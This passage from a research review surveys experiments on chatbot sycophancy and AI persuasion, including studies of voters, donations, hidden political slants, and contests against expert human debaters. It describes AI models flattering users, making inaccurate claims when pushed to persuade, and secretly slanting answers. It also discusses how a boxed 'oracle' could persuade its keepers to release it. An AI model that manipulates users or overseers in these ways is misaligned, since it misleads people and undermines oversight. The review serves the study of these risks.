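Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle from 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. Most people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them another example that fitted the true rule.

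| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot behaved much like the one Batista and Griffiths told to confirm people's guesses. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the true rule, and so would never learn that the guess was too narrow. The gap between the default and random groups is probably real, but its size is uncertain because more people in the random group left before giving a final rating. The puzzle also took about five minutes, and nobody had a stake in the answer.

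On this account, an agreeable assistant does harm mainly through what it leaves out, and much less through its compliments. Other experiments support this. In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated facts from validation and found that one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Cheng's sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and making them warmer did not change their effect. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of people solving unfamiliar problems, users gave up more of their wrong beliefs with a less sycophantic chatbot than with a more sycophantic one.

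People also seem to mistake agreement for an independent opinion. Participants in Cheng's experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who thought their adviser more objective were more strongly affected. Rathje's participants considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the questioning one highly biased. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), raters who were asked to look for sycophancy easily told highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones, but few people look for it when discussing their own problems.

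### When agreeable advice still helps

Most real answers contain information as well as agreement, and the information can matter more. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Most of the decisions affected what participants earned. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either at once or after talking for about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

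The chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it, and it flattered users in all 30 tasks. Its first replies were about as one-sided as those of 54 other models the researchers tested.

Yet people who talked to the chatbot moved away from their first leaning. Without a conversation, the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions differed by about one standard deviation. The conversation reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. People also made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

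The benefit disappeared when Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning. The share of its considerations that supported the user rose from 62% to 77%, and people's choices ended up about as far apart as if they had talked to nobody. This more sycophantic version also raised people's certainty more than the ordinary one did, but seemed to improve their accuracy less, as Batista and Griffiths would predict.

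The ordinary chatbot probably helped because more than a third of the points it mentioned went against the user's leaning, and some of those were new to the user. Someone deciding how much to invest may have overlooked a relevant fact and has little pride at stake. In a quarrel, the user has usually thought about the matter at length, and the assistant knows only what the user tells it. Conlon and Schwardmann found no difference between moral and other tasks, but sharing a few dollars with a stranger is very different from deciding whether to apologise to a sister. Their result is good evidence against the view that sycophantic advice is generally worse than none, but it is weaker evidence about the personal disputes that Cheng and colleagues studied.

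### Three weeks of agreement

All these effects come from single sessions, and they might fade or build up with repeated use. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest didn't use a chatbot. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations.

Compared with the neutral group, people in the sycophantic group became no more certain of their views over the three weeks. They did not rate themselves more favourably than the average person, and their intellectual humility did not change. Rathje and colleagues did report overconfidence, and the milder comparison may explain the difference.

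People in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), although both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The sycophantic group was also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected it to take more effort to make a friend or relative understand them, and felt less need to discuss the problem further. These effects are small, but friends and relatives are the people most likely to correct a flattering answer, so even a slight shift away from them could make later flattery more influential.

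Users of the sycophantic chatbot did feel better after their conversations and found them more helpful. Meng warned in a letter that making assistants less sycophantic could also make them seem less empathetic. Cheng's finding on tone suggests that a developer can separate sycophancy from empathy to some extent, since an assistant can be warm and still mention the other person's side.

### Whether people prefer to be flattered

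In Cheng's experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot 6–9% more, and were 13% more willing to return to it. Rathje's participants also chose validating chatbots over disagreeable ones. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, usually saying that it had understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

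Conlon and Schwardmann found a limit to this preference. Their participants considered the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current assistants may already agree with users about as much as users like. The participants may also have had more reason to value information than someone describing a quarrel, because they were trying to earn money by deciding well.

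For the selection premise, this suggests that training on users' ratings favours agreement over criticism, but may discourage flattery once it becomes excessive. If so, ratings alone would not correct an assistant that wrongly agrees with users in a pleasant, moderate way.

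## Persuasion experiments in which the AI is told to persuade

Sycophancy moves people further in a direction they have already chosen. An oracle trying to get itself released would have the harder job of changing the minds of people who initially disagreed with it. Since 2024, several large experiments have measured how well language models can do this when researchers tell them which view to argue for.

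### How researchers measure persuasion

Suppose 2,000 people rate their agreement with the statement "Britain should lower the speed limit on motorways" from 0 to 100, and the average is 40. Half of them then talk to a chatbot that argues for the lower limit. The other half, the control group, talk to a chatbot about cooking. When everyone rates the statement again, the first group averages 52 and the control group averages 42. The control group's average rose 2 points without any argument for the lower limit, perhaps because answering a question twice makes people reconsider it. The persuasion effect is therefore the 10-point difference between the two groups' final averages.

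An effect of 10 points is the average change across participants, not the percentage who changed sides. Everyone may have moved 10 points, or a fifth may have moved 50 points while the rest stayed where they were.

Chance also produces differences between groups. If final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for people's first ratings, the standard error of the difference is √(20²/1,000 + 20²/1,000), or about 0.9. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on each side, so the true effect probably lies between 8 and 12 points. With 50 people in each group, the interval would run from about 2 to 18. Many of the findings below concern differences of two to five points, which only a large experiment can detect.

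### A chatbot that corrects false beliefs

The first of these experiments to attract wide attention used persuasion to correct errors. Many psychologists thought that believers in conspiracy theories resist evidence because the theories satisfy deep needs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, considered the simpler explanation that believers had never seen counterevidence that was good enough and addressed their own reasons.

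A language model can supply evidence against almost any conspiracy theory. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* describes an experiment in which 2,190 believers told GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they accepted and the evidence they thought supported it. The model replied to that evidence point by point. Belief in the theory fell by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's checked claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

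*Science* has since attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that some of the reported values were hard to reproduce from the public data, and that the paper and its published analysis applied the criteria for screening participants inconsistently. Costello and colleagues have posted an archive of data for a correction. The 20% figure is provisional until the journal settles the matter.

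Later work supports the general finding. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes an experiment by Rand, Pennycook and colleagues in which a chatbot's arguments reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human expert. The arguments themselves, rather than any special trust in machines, seem to have persuaded people.

### Voters in three countries

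Elections are a harder test because voters already hear a great deal of persuasion. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives less than one percentage point as a realistic estimate of how much political advertising shifts vote choices. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested whether a conversation with an AI could shift them more.

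About two months before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two, chosen at random. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful and to rely on facts. According to a press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

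Waldron reports that chatbots that discussed the candidates' policies moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale and likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. The larger shift is about four times the effect of advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives different figures, with the larger shift among Harris voters, but both sources report that few Americans changed how they planned to vote.

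The effects were much larger in experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, where chatbots shifted a candidate's opponents by about 10 points. In The Star's *Studies* (2025), Rand says that roughly one in ten respondents in those two countries switched their stated vote. Americans may have moved less because they already had firm opinions of both candidates. This would fit the results of a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which fewer people presumably had firm opinions. The effects there exceeded 10 points.

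Vargiu and Nai note that the researchers compared 27 rhetorical strategies in the conversations and found that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success. Emotional appeals and direct calls to vote were less common and less effective. When Lin and colleagues stopped a chatbot from using facts, it became far less persuasive.

### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

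A second experiment, published at the same time in *Science*, tested which methods increase persuasion (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). The work involved the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the experiment, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Each model was told to defend a position using one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the user's moral values. Participants could leave after two exchanges but stayed for an average of seven, which took about nine minutes.

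The average version moved people by 9.4 points. The table shows how much several changes added to the effect.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not only to be as persuasive as it can | +2.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasion (open models) | +2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | +0.6 |
| Training the model to imitate successful conversations | +0.3 (may be chance) |
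| Giving the model information about the user | +0.4 |
| Using OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues chose replies by best-of-N sampling, scoring drafts by predicted persuasion instead of predicted approval. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change the user's opinion, and it scored at least 12 drafts at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to make much difference.

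The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference in their persuasiveness probably comes from post-training, the stage at which a developer turns a base model into an assistant. OpenAI's methods are not public, and nothing suggests that the company was trying to make the model more persuasive. But the gain was larger than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

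Personal information helped surprisingly little. The researchers gave models a user's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also age, gender, party and other details, but no method of using this information increased persuasion by as much as one point. This is some evidence against the fear that an AI would persuade mainly by exploiting a profile of its reader. The evidence is limited because every chatbot could already respond to what the user wrote, so the experiment measured only what a profile adds to a conversation.

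In a separate comparison, the same study found that talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%. By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports effects of 2.5 to 4 points and no evidence that interaction or personal targeting persuaded people more than a single generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the recent studies that disagreed with theirs as smaller, and a small study could easily miss an advantage of about three points.

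### More claims, and more false ones

Most of the methods that worked led the model to make more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim went with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other strategies. At 0.30 points each, 15 extra claims would correspond to 4.5 points.

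In a broader analysis, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between all conditions. Strategies from the psychology of persuasion did worse. Recasting an argument in terms of the user's moral values, for example, was less effective than telling the model to be persuasive.

The extra claims were also less reliable. Over the whole study, fact-checking rated 81% of claims as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 78% under other strategies but 62% when the model was told to use facts. This version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor, although it was more persuasive. Rand suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts to invent them.

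Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that false claims are themselves more persuasive, even though a model that makes up evidence can choose whatever suits its argument. When they told one large model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive than the same model with ordinary instructions to use facts. False claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy therefore seems to be a side effect of making many claims.

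The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective methods would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. In those conditions, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. A participant who received 22 claims in nine minutes would have had about 25 seconds to check each one. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advised people to prefer answers they can check, but a model optimised for persuasion makes more checkable claims than people have time to check.

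### Against expert human persuaders

These results don't show whether a skilled person could do as well. In an early comparison, 4,955 Americans read messages about vaccine mandates, election rigging and deportations (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*). GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as those of professional political consultants, and sometimes more so. Telling GPT-4 to write as a supporter of the reader's own party made its messages little more persuasive. But the consultants wrote single messages, so they couldn't respond to objections, which is much of what a good persuader does.

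Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well people and AI persuade in live conversations. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions, talked by text to a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI was one of several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was instructed to persuade through facts.

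The researchers tried hard to find people who could beat the AI at persuasion. They ran a tournament in which 1,154 members of the public tried to persuade strangers, and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against the AI. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them choose the positions they expected to argue best. They also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations each. The best persuaders in each group could win up to £1,000.

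| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues received a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
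| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | About 16 hours of paid research and 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as ordinary members of the public, but the AI was more persuasive than every human group, and on all ten issues. Of people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. No individual human persuader did better than the AI once the researchers accounted for chance.

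In two four-hour coaching sessions, the debaters practised against the AI, read its instructions and reviewed their own earlier conversations. They could see how far each participant's views had moved and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasion effect rose by only 1 point, which could be chance.

In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuader reported relying more on stories, on the other person's values or on listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and they were 6 points less persuasive than the AI's.

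### The test at human speed

In the most informative part of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI instead of helping the humans. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words and began to reply in less than a second. The researchers therefore added a version of the AI that had to wait about 92 seconds and write about 51 words per message.

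Language models are poor at keeping to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the limit each day. If *E* is the average length they wanted, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the conversations already collected, the next day's target was

ℓ = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations and the aim was an overall average of 51, the target for the remaining conversations would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words.

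The limited AI and the coached debaters were about equally persuasive, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The limited AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unlimited one, so speed and length together account for roughly all of the AI's lead.

The number of claims again probably explains the difference. The unlimited AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the limited one made about 12. Participants rated the limited AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. They also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, but these ratings fell only about half as far. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasion, and there was no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI that made the same number of claims.

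The experiment does not settle why claims persuade, because the limit changed the length and speed of the messages along with the number of claims. Each claim might persuade readers a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular reader. Readers might also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. Long, fast messages might also leave them less time to think of objections.

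Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, but participants could hardly tell the difference.

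The human-speed test comes closest to testing the old advice that an oracle should keep its answers short. Brevity helped, reducing the AI's effect by about 30%, but an AI writing 55 words at a time still moved people by nearly 10 points, as much as the best-prepared human experts in the study. Since current models do no better than champions when held to human length, the result is no evidence that they have found arguments humans couldn't. They can present more ordinary arguments than a person has time to type.

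### From opinions to actions

People can easily report a changed opinion on a survey without acting on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested behaviour directly in two experiments with 14,779 people. Conversations with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the researchers found no correlation between the AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour, so how well a version changes opinions may not predict how many signatures it produces.

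The same research showed that conversations full of information were less effective at producing political action. So for the fourth experiment against human experts, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave the AI a narrower instruction, to explain what an individual donation achieves. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

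People who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, over three times the increase of 6.6 pence among people who had talked to a canvasser. The ratio is rough, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the gap of 14.7 pence is well established. Most of the gap came from larger donations by people who would have donated anyway, although the AI also raised the share of people who donated by 6 percentage points compared with the canvassers.

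The canvassers' skills may not have transferred fully to typing, and a few pence from an unexpected bonus is a small sacrifice. The result shows that text from an AI can change what people do with real money, but not that the AI could obtain a large gift, let alone persuade an engineer to break a security rule.

### How long the effects last

Many persuasive effects disappear within days, but 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained when Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted people from their first experiment again after a month. In the American voter experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a month.

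The longest follow-up comes from the comparison with human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked 2,782 participants about the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

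One conversation therefore has little effect after most of a year. But the small effect that remains suggests that participants weren't merely telling researchers what they seemed to want to hear, because a difference produced that way probably wouldn't last for months. The AI's effect also faded no faster than the human one, although people had less time to think critically about the AI's long messages.

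Slow fading matters less when the conversation happens just before a decision. A voter may talk to a chatbot the evening before an election, and an oracle's keeper might act on an answer within the hour. Fading also matters less if people come back for more conversations, as users of assistants do. It is unknown whether repeated arguments for the same conclusion build up over weeks, because these experiments measured only the effect of single conversations.

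### Whether people would listen outside an experiment

Everyone in these studies had agreed to take part, usually for money, and faced one persuader with no opponent. Vargiu and Nai point out that real audiences can ignore a message and hear many others that contradict it. Rand similarly says that people have to engage with a chatbot before it can persuade them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their results, because the long, dense conversations that work best may also be the ones people are least willing to have.

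The effect on a whole population could therefore be tiny. If 2% of an electorate had such a conversation and each person moved 10 points, average opinion would move by 0.2 points. A political campaign may gain more by reaching more people than by persuading each person more effectively.

Some evidence partly answers these objections. Participants in the 2025 study could have left early without losing their pay, and most carried on. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues divided their participants into 49 groups and found the AI's lead in 45 of them. They also note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters. Earlier field experiments found that text messages from human volunteers can affect whether people vote.

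The evidence shows that the channel exists and that people use it, but none of it comes from a field trial of an AI persuader, so we can only guess how large the effect would be in a real campaign. These experiments also did not test spoken conversation, where a person's voice, reputation or friendship with the listener may matter more than how fast an AI can type.

The objection is weaker for an oracle. Its keepers built it in order to read its answers, so it does not have to compete for their attention, and the scenario in the 2012 warning requires only one of them to give way. The keepers are otherwise better protected than survey participants, because they know the subject, can consult colleagues, and have been told that the machine may be manipulating them. Being told is not complete protection, since the views of Lin's American participants shifted even though they knew their chatbot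 would try to persuade them. It is unclear how much being told helps, because the experiment had no comparable group that was not told.

### Steering on instruction

A chatbot arguing for Harris moved Trump's supporters towards her and slightly strengthened the support of people who already preferred her, so, unlike with a flattering assistant, users with opposite views moved in the same direction. The models could persuade people to favour either candidate and either side of most issues. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also cite work from 2026 in which language models convinced people to believe conspiracy theories, whereas Costello and colleagues had used them to talk people out of such beliefs.

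These experiments show that AI systems have the persuasive ability the steering premise requires, at least for opinions and small donations. The premise also requires the system to choose the outcome itself, but in these experiments the researchers always chose it. The immediate danger therefore comes from people, since anyone who can give a model instructions can use it to persuade others. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could sway public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

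An assistant could also acquire an aim through training. In the 2025 study, the model that predicted opinion change rewarded replies for moving people towards a position the researchers had set. If a company rewarded an assistant for sales in the same way, the assistant would push customers towards buying, even without an instruction to do so. The aim would still be the company's, but users would have no instruction to discover.

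The trials were not designed to detect an aim that a model had acquired by itself. A model that favoured one side might argue better for it, and the American chatbots did move Trump's supporters further than they moved Harris's. But the same gap would appear if Trump's supporters were easier to move, or if there were more good arguments against their candidate. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to study what models do when nobody has told them which side to take.

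## Influence from ordinary answers, with no instruction to persuade

People consult an oracle for information or advice, so studies of ordinary answers are the closest available test of the influence premise. In some of these studies, researchers use an unmodified commercial model and measure whether its users' views change. In others, they secretly give the model a political slant. Studies of the second kind can show how people respond to a slant, but not whether everyday answers contain one.

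### Models left as they are

Assistants have political leanings, at least on questionnaires. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put 46 policy questions from a large survey of American voters to about 40 models, and every model came out on the Democratic side of the scale. But the questionnaire required the models to answer "support" or "oppose", and few users do that. They therefore also gave five newer models about a thousand political questions that people had asked ChatGPT. Three other models judged whether each answer was liberal, conservative or neutral.

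Between 64% and 80% of the newer models' answers were neutral. Liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones by 7 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast and by nearly 24 for Mistral Large 3, with the other models in between. The judges often disagreed, so these figures are rough.

Post-training seems to produce much of this leaning. In the three model families that Aldahoul and colleagues compared, most base models answered near the political centre, while the finished assistants answered much like strong Democrats. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, found a similar gap between base and finished models in how they described the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Neither team could tell which part of post-training was responsible. It may be the human ratings, the examples that developers write or something else.

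Potter and colleagues then tested whether conversations with the models move voters. In May and June 2024, when Biden was still Trump's opponent, 695 registered voters each had five exchanges about the candidates with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. A control group of 240 wrote down their own thoughts instead. Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after. Compared with the control group, the conversations added 1.5 to 2.3 points to Biden's share, depending on the model. Trump's supporters moved 2.5 points towards Biden and undecided voters moved 4.2, while Biden's supporters did not move.

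The headline result is larger, with Biden's lead in the sample growing from 0.7% to 4.6%. But anyone who gave Biden more than 50 points counted as a Biden voter, so an undecided person who moved from 50 to 51 counted as a new Biden voter.

Potter and colleagues did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but they used a system prompt to instruct the models to include their "own subjective thoughts" on the candidates' policies in every reply, and to keep this instruction secret. Participants therefore read far more opinion than ordinary answers contain.

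Aldahoul and colleagues removed that complication in a preregistered experiment with 1,523 Americans. For each of four subjects (gun control, immigration, policing and taxes), they picked the models whose questionnaire answers were most liberal and most conservative. Some participants talked to a model told only to stay on topic and behave naturally, and others to a model told to argue for one side. After three minutes, participants said whether they supported or opposed a policy proposal.

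The natural conversations had no detectable effect. The estimate was −0.2 percentage points, and the confidence interval ruled out any effect as large as the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. Telling the models to argue a side moved people by 10.6 points more than the natural conversations did. Excluding participants who typed nothing during the three minutes barely changed the result. Voters' opinions of Trump and Biden are presumably at least as firm as their opinions on taxes, so the instruction to voice opinions probably explains much of the shift that Potter and colleagues saw.

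Another experiment with ordinary models did find that users' views changed. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed a set of policy proposals and the rest discussed travel. The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who had them said the model had changed their views.

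On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on American policy and 1.30 points on rules for AI chatbots, counting movement in either direction. People rarely give the same number when they answer a question twice, so the conversations caused only part of the change. Hewitt and colleagues describe the shifts as modest compared with those in experiments that tell a model to persuade.

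The six models had very similar effects, although their ratings differed considerably. Participants found DeepSeek V3.1 accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 considerably less so. How much people like an answer seems to be a poor guide to how much it influences them.

The two experiments' results are compatible. Hewitt and colleagues recorded small shifts in opinion on proposals that many people have rarely considered, such as ranked-choice voting or hydrogen fuel. Aldahoul and colleagues recorded only whether someone ended up for or against a proposal, after a shorter conversation on a more familiar subject, and looked specifically for movement towards the model's own side. An ordinary answer can change someone's mind by supplying a fact they lacked, without moving them towards the side the model picks on a questionnaire.

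### Models with a hidden slant

The effects are clearer when researchers add the slant themselves. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave each of 299 Democrats and Republicans one of three versions of GPT-3.5. Using a hidden instruction, they told the model to respond as a "radical right US Republican", a radical left Democrat or a neutral citizen. They also told it which side to take on each subject and to avoid words such as "conservative" that would reveal the slant, but they did not tell it to change anyone's mind.

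Participants first used the model to learn about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end by divorce, and the Lacey Act, a 1900 law against illegal trade in wildlife and plants. About 81% of opening messages just asked what the subject was, which is how people might question an oracle. The liberal version of the model made members of both parties less favourable to the conservative proposals, and the conservative version made both less favourable to the liberal ones.

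In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing a city's spare money among four services. They proposed a division, got the model's advice and then made a final decision. The table shows how the shares changed, in percentage points, when the model's slant opposed the participant's party.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative version | Republicans with the liberal version |
|---|---|---|
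| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Some of these changes might have happened with neutral advice too. Compared with people who used the neutral version, Democrats clearly shifted on education and veterans, and Republicans on education and public safety.

Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the conversations to see how the slant worked. The three versions used much the same persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values, but discussed different aspects of the decision. The conservative version talked more about security and safety, and the liberal version more about fairness. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) also examined framing, using chatbots that seemed neutral but stressed a value such as fiscal conservatism. It concluded that subtle framing can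 shape value-driven judgements without misinformation.

About 54% of the people who used a slanted version recognised that it was biased, but they were swayed about as much as those who did not. This is only weak evidence that noticing bias gives little protection, because the experiment was small and people who notice bias may differ from others in many ways.

A warning may work better. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. Most of the effect remained, but the warning made ChatGPT less effective at correcting a mistake. A general warning about bias reduces people's trust in accurate answers as well as slanted ones.

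A slanted AI assistant can also influence people's opinions while helping them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. The assistant changed both the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards. Fisher and colleagues put the assistant's effect on expressed views at about half a standard deviation, but add that studies of AI writing suggestions have had mixed results.

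Unlike an oracle's answers, a writing assistant's suggestions become the user's own words. People may grow attached to an argument once they have written it themselves, and they may never think of the suggestion as a claim to check. An oracle that drafts a report for its keepers could influence them in the same way.

All of these experiments measured immediate effects. For the effect of a slanted source over years, the best comparison is cable news. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. The effect of an assistant's slant could build up in the same way, or competing sources could cancel it out. The assistants Fisher and colleagues tested were much more partisan than a normal one, so the results show what a company or government could do with a hidden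 instruction, not what assistants now do by default.

### One question with two accurate answers

An answer can push someone towards a choice without containing a false statement. Suppose a borrower asks an assistant whether to fix the rate on her £200,000 interest-only mortgage. The fixed deal charges 4.8% for five years, and leaving it early costs £6,000. The variable rate is 4.3% today. It was above 4.8% in six of the last fifteen years and below it in the other nine. The table sets out two possible answers part by part.

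| Part of the answer | An answer that favours fixing | An answer that favours the variable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of facts | The variable rate was above 4.8% in six of the last fifteen years. | Leaving the fixed deal early would cost you £6,000. |
| Framing | For £83 a month, you would know exactly what you will pay. | If rates stay where they are, fixing will cost you £5,000 extra. |
| Confidence | Nobody can say where rates will go. | The variable rate is usually below 4.8%. |
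| Next step | Shall I list the documents you need to lock in this rate? | Shall I work out what you could do with the money you save? |

Both answers are factually accurate, and the two prices are the same, since £83 a month for five years is about £5,000. But £83 sounds like a small fee for peace of mind, while £5,000 sounds like a loss. The suggested next step also matters, because the borrower can accept it with one word but has to think of a new question to explore the other option.

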